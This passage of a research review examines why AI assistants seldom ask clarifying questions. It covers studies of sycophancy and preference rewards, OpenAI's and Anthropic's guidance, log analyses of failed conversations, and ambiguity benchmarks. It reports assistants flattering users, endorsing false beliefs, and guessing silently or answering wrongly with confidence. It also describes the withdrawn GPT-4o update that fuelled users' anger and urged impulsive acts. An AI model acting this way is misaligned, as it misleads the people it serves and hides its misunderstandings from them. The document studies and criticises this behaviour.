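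The gap in questions is narrower than the one Shaikh and colleagues found, but it is in the same direction. Prompting again had little effect, as descriptions and examples of coaching methods barely changed what most of the models did. Chen and colleagues conclude that closing the gap will probably take training. Their set-up may have widened the gap, because each model wrote a single sentence at a time and a question had to take the place of an instruction.

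Replacing one message at a time also doesn't show how a model's own earlier messages affect the rest of a conversation. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied whole conversations instead. One partner described twelve pictures of baskets, none with an obvious name, so that the other could put them in order. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets. Pairs of people gained about 4 percentage points of accuracy per round while using fewer words, whereas pairs of GPT-5.2 copies lost about 5 points per round. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy fell by about 15 points per round. When the person described them to GPT-5.2, accuracy showed no clear change. The researchers had turned off the model's reasoning to keep its replies quick, so it might do better with reasoning on. They measured success and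 effort but did not count clarifying questions. Still, the pairs that included the model did not build up the common ground that let pairs of people improve.

In all these experiments, researchers set up a task and gave the model a role in it. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) extends the study of grounding acts to conversations between models and their actual users.

### What people ask about

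People let many ambiguities pass without asking about them. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues from a building game set in Minecraft, in which an "architect" who can see the target structure tells a "builder" which coloured blocks to place. The dialogues contain 182 clarifying questions and 218 requests for confirmation, such as "like that?" They also contain 40 expressions, such as "that" or "the red end", that could refer to more than one thing. Only one of the 40 had a clarifying question about it nearby.

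The human builders asked about the task instead. One who was told to put down two orange blocks asked how to orient them, and another asked what colour some new blocks should be. When a reference was unclear, they usually acted on their best guess and then checked. This is sensible when a misplaced block is easy to remove, and often the reference didn't affect what the builder had to do, as when an architect said "that's perfect". But guessing sometimes wasted effort. One builder was told to put a block on each side of "the previous one", picked the wrong block and had to redo the work.

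Madge and colleagues report the reverse pattern in language models, which asked more about references and less about the task. Given the instruction about "the previous one", a model asked which of two places the architect meant. The evidence for the contrast is slight. On the 16 ambiguous references to something in the game world, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, asked a relevant question five times and the people never did. Only one person judged relevance. The paper gives no comparable count for questions about the task, only examples in which models asked much the same questions as people. The models were also told that they "MUST include a question" if anything was potentially unclear, and the people were not. The experiment therefore shows that models can spot an ambiguous reference when told to look for one, but it is weak evidence of what they would do unprompted.

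Madge and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps. Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions when it answered directly, 303 when told to think step by step, and 327 when also shown a worked example. DeepSeek-R1 8B, which was trained to reason before answering, asked 354. Madge and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning makes models ask more. However, the worked example ended in a clarifying question, so it taught the model to ask as well as to reason, and DeepSeek-R1 differs from Llama 2 in many other ways. The cleanest comparison is between Llama 2 answering directly and thinking step by step. Its questions rose from 276 to 303, but relevant questions about the 16 ambiguous references rose only from none to one. Since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues saw the opposite effect in GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning may help a model notice that something is missing, but it can also lead the model to justify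 an answer instead of asking.

### Whether preference data reward agreement

Rewards for agreeableness could also discourage checking, and researchers have studied those rewards in more detail. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness. They estimated how much each feature affected which reply people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. However, no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful replies also had an advantage.

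Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher in 45% of cases. Some kinds of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning with this preference model, but using it to pick the best of several replies reduced others. The model being trained was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

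Later work has narrowed the claim about human raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, scored replies in three collections of human judgements on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on rival models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws raters from five countries. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. On invalid moral claims, raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

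*ELEPHANT* (2025) reports a finding more relevant to false premises. Among replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice, the preferred ones were more emotionally validating and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. If this holds generally, raters reward a warm tone but not accommodation itself.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in the scores turns into behaviour. Let *p* be the probability that the model agrees with a false belief before preference optimisation, and *p′* the probability afterwards. In an idealised version of the training, their result amounts to

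*p′* / (1 − *p′*) = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*m*₁ / *m*₀).

Here *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*βr*) over agreeing replies and *m*₀ is the average over correcting ones, where *r* is a reply's score and *β* is how strongly training favours high scores. If the model agrees 30% of the time and the ratio *m*₁/*m*₀ is 1.5, the agreement rate rises to 39%. If corrections score better, the ratio is below 1 and the rate falls.

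Shapira and colleagues had publicly available scoring models rate 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many questions in which the user voiced a mistaken belief. Agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and correcting replies did on the rest. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the best-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

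The formula applies to any feature of a reply, including whether it asks a clarifying question. A model that asks in 20% of ambiguous cases would drop to 11% if questions had half the weight of direct answers. Mistral asked in 0.5% of messages after fine-tuning, so halving that rate would have removed only two or three questions from Shaikh and colleagues' sample. An experiment of that size can't detect a reward against asking once a model hardly ever asks.

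Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested cause most directly, by changing the reward itself. They trained Llama 3.2 3B using another model as judge, with instructions that either emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness. For social harmony, they told the judge to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, models trained under the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% under the suppressed versions. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the gap grew throughout training. However, they had picked these values because they expected the effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave differences in both directions. Rewards can therefore cause sycophancy, but this effect was small even in conditions chosen to produce it.

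Most of the sycophancy may come from training stages before preference optimisation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at every stage for which the developers had released a version. They measured whether the models gave up a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and flattered or spared the user in personal advice. Across the three models and three measures, preference optimisation raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The fine-tuned versions already scored at least 92% as high as the versions that followed preference optimisation. On personal advice, scores rose by 27 to 35 points between pretraining and the end of fine-tuning. Acceptance of the user's framing, by contrast, was already high after pretraining in most of the models and changed little from then on.

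The three models are small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also note that larger models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and that those models had been through preference optimisation. The larger models could have learned a tendency to agree and passed it to the smaller ones through the examples they wrote. This limits what can be concluded about human preferences as the original source of sycophancy, but the result does show that removing preference optimisation from these three models would have left most of their sycophancy in place.

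### Weighing the four explanations

The evidence directly supports the idea that rewards based on a single reply discourage follow-up questions. Models in both families asked them less often after preference optimisation, and the winning replies in one preference dataset contained fewer questions. The support is weaker for clarifying questions, because only their placement got worse. None of these experiments compared rewards for one reply with rewards for a whole conversation, so they can't show whether the changes came from rewarding single replies or from something else raters might dislike about questions, such as making a reply look unfinished.

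A shortage of examples better explains why Mistral hardly ever asked clarifying questions before preference optimisation began. In most of its fine-tuning conversations, the assistant asked no questions. Llama complicates this explanation, because after pretraining it asked clarifying questions about as often as people did. It had learned from human text that speakers in such conversations ask what the other person means, so the shortage can't be in the pretraining data.

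Llama's questions rarely came at the same points as people's, though, and GPT-3.5's prompted questions apparently never did. This suggests that the models couldn't tell when a question was needed, as one would expect if they failed to detect ambiguity. But the mismatch could also arise because several moments in a supportive conversation suit a question equally well. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing models on requests whose ambiguity is known in advance.

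These studies do not show that agreeableness causes the lack of questions, because none of them changed how much a model agreed and then counted its clarifying questions. Yang and colleagues found that agreeableness in personal advice grew most by the end of fine-tuning, while Shaikh and colleagues found no detectable effect of fine-tuning on how well grounding acts matched people's. This mismatch is evidence against a causal link, but it is only suggestive because the two studies used different models. Many of the missing questions also would not have contradicted anyone. For example, a student who calls herself the leader of her class has no reason to mind being asked whether she means head girl.

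Agreeableness is a more plausible cause when checking means telling users that they are wrong. The preference model for Claude 2 gave bare corrections very low scores, and training against such scores could teach a model to let false premises pass. Even in these cases, though, the models had a strong tendency to accept a user's framing before preference training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a reply endorses a false belief. Researchers could train one model with that penalty and one without, then give both the same ambiguous requests to see whether less agreement leads to more questions.

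## Developers' rules and records of real conversations

How often an assistant asks questions depends on its training and also on the rules its developer writes, some of which tell it to ask less. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a guideline on asking questions. Researchers have also used logs of real conversations to count how often assistants ask them in practice.

### What developers tell assistants to do

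In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, much as Horvitz did with LookOut. The assistant should first try to fill the gap from context, files or the web. If it is still unsure, it should by default "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what information would improve the result, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear. Instead of asking a trivial question, the assistant may do better to make an assumption that the user can correct.

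Some of OpenAI's examples treat similar requests differently. If someone wants help with a Valentine's card to their husband, the assistant should ask about tone and shared memories, because a generic card would be of little use. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to cover another Rochester. OpenAI marks asking "which Rochester?" as a violation. But when someone asks who is on the Giants' roster, guessing is the violation, unless the assistant has reason to think the user follows a particular team. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Presumably it expects most people to mean the Rochester in New York, but doesn't expect most to mean any one of the three Giants teams it lists. A wrong guess would be easy to catch in either case, since the answer names the city or the team.

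The rules are stricter for actions that are hard to undo. In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI also warns against asking for confirmation of trivial steps, because users might get used to approving everything. Their approval would then be weak evidence that they understood what they were approving.

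OpenAI gives its advice on clarifying questions the lowest level of authority, so context alone can override it. For example, a developer who asks for code to be translated and returned as "only valid javascript" has in effect ruled out questions. OpenAI recommends that the assistant instead use a code comment to state its assumption about where the code will run. The rule against sycophancy ranks higher, and only an explicit instruction can override it. OpenAI also wants the assistant to act like a conscientious employee, who politely pushes back when a request goes against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision.

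OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. On 29 October 2026, the company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they give little guidance on difficult cases.

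Anthropic's guidance for Claude is similar. In the constitution it published in January 2026, a long statement of how Claude should behave, Anthropic notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working. It could ask a question and carry on in the meantime, for example, or make choices that are easy to see and undo. Anthropic asks for more caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. It has been more direct in its system prompts, the standing instructions it places before every conversation. In the late 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic told Claude to try to answer even an ambiguous question before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question per reply.

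Companies also have a commercial reason to want their assistants to ask fewer questions. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it advertised that the model delivers what people ask for "with less back and forth". GPT-5.4 can also show its plan at the start of a long answer so that the user can redirect it, which is close to the strategy Paek and Horvitz called declaring an intention before acting. An assistant may ask few questions because its developer wants it to, regardless of what its training data and rewards alone would have produced.

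OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested the models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test has fewer than three conversations per point on average, so the results show almost nothing about clarifying questions. It also leaves out tasks in which the assistant takes actions, where a wrong guess can do the most damage.

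### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

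OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

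The episode fits the evidence that rewards can increase agreement, and it happened in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so its explanation is an informed judgement. It also did not report whether the model asked fewer clarifying questions after the update. The people who tried the model in the trial seemed to like it, which shows how little a company can learn about such problems from users' immediate reactions.

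### Who clarifies and who corrects

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled the grounding acts in samples from three collections of English conversations: WildChat, Bing Chat and MultiWOZ. (Shaikh had also led the 2023 experiments that put GPT-3.5 in a human speaker's place.) WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. Bing Chat was Microsoft's assistant, which also ran on OpenAI's models. In MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant, so it provides a rough human baseline.

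| Measure | AI assistants (WildChat and Bing Chat) | Human assistants (MultiWOZ) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| User's turns that repair or reword a request | 23% | 7% |
| Assistant's turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User's follow-ups for each one from the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that users clarified three times as often as the AI assistants did. But the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the AI assistants' rate was not low by comparison. Users may simply have more to ask about, because a long answer can raise more questions than a one-line request. The gap in follow-ups also reflects the two roles, because Shaikh and colleagues count requests such as "Can you make it longer?" as follow-ups, and these usually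 come from the user.

Users' reactions are better evidence of a problem. They repaired or reworded their requests about three times as often with an AI assistant as with a human one. Some gave up on a conversation and tried again in a new one. Among WildChat users with more than one conversation, 10.7% of conversations began with a correction or rewording of a request from the previous half hour. Studying each conversation separately would miss these. However, Shaikh and colleagues caution that the three collections are difficult to compare directly because their tasks differ. An open-ended request for a story leaves more room for disappointment than a request for a restaurant booking.

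The AI assistants often gave extra material where they might have asked a question. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user asks for a story, and the assistant explains how to plan one, then adds an example. Shaikh and colleagues treat such replies as an inefficient way to handle uncertainty, since one part of a long answer may be what the user wanted. This is a version of the hedging that Herlihy and colleagues describe, so an assistant that doesn't ask may still be allowing for more than one reading. But many long replies cover only one reading, and the label doesn't distinguish them from replies that cover several.

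Users were also more likely to address a failure if they had done so in their previous turn. In WildChat, the probability was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 after a turn that addressed a failure. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, which suggests that an early misunderstanding makes later ones more likely.

A mixture of easy and hard conversations could produce much the same pattern. If users addressed a failure in 40% of turns in hard conversations and 5% in easy ones, and a fifth of conversations were hard, the overall rate would be 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12, as in WildChat. Two thirds of the conversations with a first correction would be hard, so the chance of another correction would be about 0.67 × 0.40 + 0.33 × 0.05 = 0.28. This is close to the observed 0.30, although no failure in this example causes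 another.

Shaikh and colleagues found some evidence that certain requests are more likely to go wrong than others, whatever the assistant answers. They trained a small model to predict what kind of grounding act the user's next message would contain, without showing it the assistant's reply. It scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so part of the trouble was predictable from the request alone. If so, an early question should help with those requests even if failures don't compound. Shaikh and colleagues later used the model's predictions to pick requests for a benchmark called RIFTS.

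### Too few acknowledgements or too many

Shaikh and colleagues also conclude that AI assistants acknowledge too much and so give a false sense of understanding. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, GPT-3.5 produced far fewer acknowledgements than people.

The two studies defined acknowledgements differently. The 2023 study counted a message only if it contained nothing but an acknowledgement. The 2025 study also counted an opening phrase, such as "I understand. I will write you a story" followed by the story, and it counted repeating part of the request, as in "I can help you write a story". A model that begins every answer with "I understand" would score zero by the first definition and 100% by the second. The settings also differed, and a person comforting someone in distress has more reason to say only "I see" than an assistant asked for a story.

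Both results can therefore be true. A speaker can add something or correct a misunderstanding right after a standalone "I see", but when an assistant begins a long reply with "I understand", the speaker has to wait until it has already answered or acted.

### Failures that users don't mention

Repairs reveal only the problems that users react to. To find the others, Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a Claude model to tag nearly 200,000 English conversations from WildChat, most of them with GPT-4, for signs of trouble such as a correction, a factual error or an unmet goal. They called a failure invisible if the user didn't reach the goal but gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

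Potts and Sudhof left out requests that the assistant had refused at once. Of the remaining 168,563 conversations, 29,640 (18%) were failures. In 78% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, so about one conversation in seven was an invisible failure. In the most common type, which they call "the drift", the assistant addresses a goal that is related to the user's but different. In the next most common, "the confidence trap", it gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

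Part of the 78% arises because the user wrote only one message in 63.5% of the conversations, so there was no later turn in which to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 54.7%. That figure better indicates how often people who continue a conversation don't object to a failure.

Invisible failures are also a wider category than false common ground, because they include wrong answers to questions that the assistant understood. Potts and Sudhof's "silent mismatch" category seems closer to misunderstanding, but it also includes factual errors and cases where the assistant avoids the task without openly refusing. Their counts therefore can't be used to calculate how often assistants misunderstand users.

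In a second analysis, Potts and Sudhof had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, classify 1,038 of the failures by whether they came from a lack of ability or from how the assistant behaved in the conversation. The model attributed 58% mainly to behaviour, 7% mainly to ability and 33% substantially to both. In 79% of the cases, the assistant produced an answer when it could have pointed out an ambiguity or asked for details. In 45%, the request was genuinely ambiguous and the assistant went ahead without saying so, which is closer to false common ground.

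These percentages come from a sample that deliberately included at least 100 cases of each type of failure, so they may differ from the rates among all failures. More importantly, the model didn't examine successful conversations in the same way. Assistants in these logs rarely ask for clarification, so many conversations that ended well may also include an ambiguous request that the assistant answered by guessing, without saying so. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much answering without asking first raises the risk of failure.

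The reviewing model also rated 94% of the failures as likely to persist with a more capable assistant, nearly all of them "probably" rather than "definitely". These ratings are predictions about conversations that never took place. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so researchers could check them by applying the same tags to conversations with current models.

One result suggests that complaints give developers a skewed picture of failures. Lack of ability was the main cause of 20% of visible failures, but of only 1 to 5% of failures in most of the invisible types. Visible failures were also unusually common in software development, where users are often experts and can run the code to check it, while drift was unusually common in creative writing. A company that waits for complaints will therefore hear more about broken code than about stories that drifted from what the user wanted.

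### Friction in conversations with Claude

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent models. It analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The researchers, at Stanford University, wrote questions about the conversations but never saw them. Anthropic used its own software, Clio, to have a model answer the questions for each conversation and return grouped results.

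Shao and colleagues define friction as anything that impedes or slows the user's progress towards a goal, including misunderstandings, wrong outputs, unmet expectations and "clarification loops". By this definition, 49.7% of conversations contained friction. This is far higher than Potts and Sudhof's 18%, but it doesn't mean Claude failed more often than GPT-4, because a conversation with one mistake that the user quickly corrects counts as friction, though the user may end up with exactly what they wanted. A useful clarifying question might also count if the classifier labelled it a delay. An assistant that checked its understanding more often could therefore cause more friction while failing less often.

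| Who caused the friction | Share of conversations with friction | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 19.4% | Request lacked detail (18.8%) |
| The model | 38.6% | Limited ability (28.5%), made-up information (8.3%) |
| Both | 42.0% | Request lacked detail and the model misread it |

Requests that lacked detail played a part in about 61% of the conversations with friction, or roughly 30% of all conversations. The classifier attributes this friction to the user, which is debatable. On Clark and Brennan's account, the listener shares the work of specifying a request, so an assistant that doesn't ask about a vague one is at least partly responsible for the trouble that results. Requests in the study averaged 2.74 on a scale from 1 (vague goals) to 6 (precise instructions). They were only about 20% more specific in high-stakes tasks than in trivial ones, so assistants can't count on users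 to spell things out even when mistakes have serious consequences.

Users took active steps to deal with friction in 78.7% of the conversations where it occurred. They corrected the misunderstanding or supplied missing material in 49.7%, and reworded the request in 22.3%. Corrections led to progress 61.8% of the time, and attempts to find out what had gone wrong, such as asking Claude a clarifying question, did so 67.1% of the time. Rewording worked less well, perhaps because rewording alone doesn't tell the assistant what it got wrong, or because people resort to it when the problem is harder to fix.

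This differs from Potts and Sudhof's finding that users gave no overt sign of 78% of failures, largely because the two studies looked for different things. A classifier searching for friction is most likely to find it where a user objects or tries again, so most of the cases it finds will contain a response. Potts and Sudhof started from goals that users hadn't achieved and checked whether the users had complained. The populations also differ. Most WildChat users wrote a single message, while even trivial tasks in the Claude data took an average of 6.5 turns. Neither study can show what share of all misunderstandings users notice.

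### What logs leave out

In all three studies a model assigned the labels, and the checks on those labels were limited. Shaikh and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own on 30 conversations. Agreement was reasonable, averaging 0.75 out of 1 across the different acts, but the researchers had at first often disagreed with each other about which questions were clarifications and which were follow-ups. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations alongside the model's analysis, which may have made them more inclined to accept it. They also had two other models label 2,000 conversations and got a similar mix of failures, which is reassuring, though different models can make the same mistakes.

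The Claude study had the weakest check. For each question, Shao and colleagues compared a model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. The model's answers matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they revised the instructions until every answer matched on those same ten. Because they used these conversations to write the instructions, the perfect agreement doesn't show how accurate the labels are on new ones, and the researchers couldn't check the labels on the Claude conversations because they had no access to them.

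Small labelling errors distort the rates of rare acts most. Suppose a model recognises 80% of clarifications but also mislabels 1% of other turns as clarifications. If it labels 2% of assistants' turns as clarifications, the true rate is about 1.3%, and about half of those labels are wrong. If it labels 6% of users' turns that way, the true rate is about 6.3%. Users would then clarify about five times as often as assistants, rather than the three times that the labels suggest. Other kinds of error could shrink the gap instead.

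Even perfect labels would miss misunderstandings that nobody notices during the conversation. In the desktop example, the log would contain the request, the reply "Got it", the deletion and perhaps a "thanks". If the user discovers the loss a week later, the log won't show it. Counting repairs can also make a worse assistant look better. Suppose one assistant misreads 10% of requests and its users notice 80% of the mistakes, while another misreads 15% and its users notice 40%. The first will show repairs after 8% of requests and the second after only 6%. An assistant that states its assumptions may likewise look worse in a log because its users catch more of its mistakes.

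Potts and Sudhof's method doesn't rely on repairs, but a model reading a log can infer what the user meant only from the user's words. It can detect a mismatch if the request was clear or a later message reveals the intention. If the user wrote only "clean up my desktop", the model may interpret the request the same way the assistant did and mark the conversation as a success. A more capable model won't solve this, because the missing information was never in the log. Only the user can supply it, so some researchers ask participants directly what they meant and understood.

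## Tests with ambiguous or incomplete requests

Researchers can't tell from a conversation log what the user meant, but they can decide the intended meaning in advance when they build a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the replies. They find or write a request that leaves something open, hide the intended meaning from the assistant, and record whether the assistant asks about it. They also have to decide whether it should have asked.

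### When a question counts as right

Many tests draw on AmbigQA, a dataset that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2020. AmbigQA showed that more than half of the questions in an existing collection had several plausible answers, according to *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026). For each of these questions, it lists more specific versions that have one answer each. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. CLAMBER, a 2024 benchmark by Tong Zhang and colleagues, sorted ambiguities into types and tested whether models could both notice them and write a suitable clarifying question.

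An assistant doesn't always need to ask a clarifying question when a request has more than one plausible answer. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) uses conversations in which a user may mean any of several items, such as jackets, and treats a clarifying question as right only if the reply would narrow down the candidates. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) filtered their test questions by how people would normally read them. They kept "What did Bernoulli discover?" because several notable scientists had that name, and dropped "What is Neymar known for?" because nearly everyone means the same person.

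A benchmark also needs clear requests as controls. Without them, an assistant that always asked a question would get a perfect score. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requests, that assistant would score 50%, the same as one that never asked.

Sometimes an assistant states an assumption and goes ahead, instead of asking a question or guessing silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tests AI agents that write research reports, puts these replies in a separate category. Most of the tests below give no credit for them, although OpenAI's Model Spec often recommends this approach. An assistant can therefore get a low score even if it noticed the ambiguity and handled it reasonably.

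### RIFTS

Shaikh and colleagues built the RIFTS benchmark from the opening messages of WildChat conversations, using the forecaster they had trained to predict a user's next grounding act. To train it, they inserted a marker after each user message to show what the user did next, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict the marker. The forecaster scored a modest 0.61, while GPT-4o-mini with a few examples in its prompt scored 0.51, barely better than chance. They kept messages for which the forecaster's prediction was correct and selected those with the most confident predictions, which gave 1,740 tasks in four groups of similar size.

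| What the user does next | Reply that counts as correct | Example | Models' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows up or acknowledges | Follow-up question | A request for a short blog name | 1.6% |
| Repairs or rewords the request | Clarifying question | "I need to remove a heart" | 2.0% |
| Asks for clarification | Clarifying question | "What causes tailbone pain?" | 3.1% |
| None of these | Neither kind of question | Which of two slogans is better | 96.1% |

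The seven models, which were current in early 2025 or older, averaged 23% overall. They were right on 96% of the tasks that needed no question and on about 2% of those that did. The reasoning model o3-mini did no better than GPT-4o, at 25%.

The models' scores show that they almost always answered without asking a question. An assistant that never asked anything would score 24% on the test set, because that is the share of tasks that need no question. Choosing at random among the three kinds of reply would score 33%, which is better than the models did, but only by asking needless questions on two thirds of the clear tasks.

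Shaikh and colleagues then used a forecaster to decide when to add an instruction to the prompt. If it predicted a repair or a clarification, they instructed Llama 3.1 8B to ask a clarifying question, and if it predicted a follow-up, to add a follow-up question. Accuracy rose from about 24% to 54%. However, two of the four groups call for a clarifying question, so a model that always asked one would score 50%. The forecaster was also built the same way as the one that selected the test tasks, although on different conversations, so the result partly measures how well two similar forecasters agree.

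A more basic problem with the labels is that what a user does next doesn't reliably show what the assistant should have done. Someone who asks about tailbone pain may then want an unfamiliar word in the answer explained, but that doesn't mean the assistant should have asked a question first. Words typical of this group include "bitcoin" and "beginners", which suggests that many of these users were new to a subject. One task in the repair group asks for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. The request is clear enough, and Shaikh and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the model's lack of current information, which a clarifying question wouldn't supply.

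Shaikh and colleagues assume that some requests, such as "write me a resume" with no further details, will lead to trouble whatever the assistant replies. This is plausible for a resume, since nobody can write one without knowing the person's work history. For many other requests, a better answer might have avoided the need for repair. The forecaster learned from users' reactions to the models in WildChat, so some of its labels may reflect those models' weaknesses.

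### Recognising ambiguity without asking

A model that doesn't ask a clarifying question may have failed to detect the ambiguity, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. To distinguish these cases, Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. The models answered the questions in one condition and judged whether each was ambiguous in another. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

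| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Nine of the ten models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions when judging them, but none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them when answering. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing".

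The models were worse at recognising ambiguity than this suggests, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the clear ones, a difference of 18 percentage points. The largest difference for any model was 24 points, and Qwen2.5 14B hardly distinguished the two kinds. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it labelled a question ambiguous, it would have done so for most of the clear questions too.

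Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct, though. Tang and colleagues found that AmbigQA's lists of answers are often incomplete or contain errors, so some questions counted as clear may have a second reading that the annotators missed.

Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The models answered more accurately with the passages, but eight of the ten asked for clarification of ambiguous questions even less often, and the other two showed no change. GPT-4o stopped asking. Yet the passages made it better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, widening the difference between its judgements of the two from 18 points to 27. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. An assistant that searches the web before replying may be affected in the same way, since it will usually find something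 that fits one of the readings.

The experiment made clarifying questions unlikely, because the prompt told the models to answer and there was no user to reply. A person taking a quiz under the same instructions would probably guess too. The models were also well behind today's, and the newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-4.1.

Tang and colleagues add that a model might not ask a clarifying question because it has learned only one of the possible answers, for example if it has learned about only one *Jungle Book* film. They gave models the more specific questions and counted how many of the valid answers each model could give. Larger models gave more of them, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set. GPT-5.5 also had to list every plausible answer to each of 100 carefully checked questions. In only 35 cases, its list exactly matched the set of answers it was known to be able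 to give.

Tang and colleagues conclude that a model should ask only if it knows at least two valid answers. This seems too strict for an assistant. Someone who has never heard of the 2016 film may still know that popular stories are often remade, and can ask which version the user means. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model can recognise but can't answer.

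### Requests with missing details

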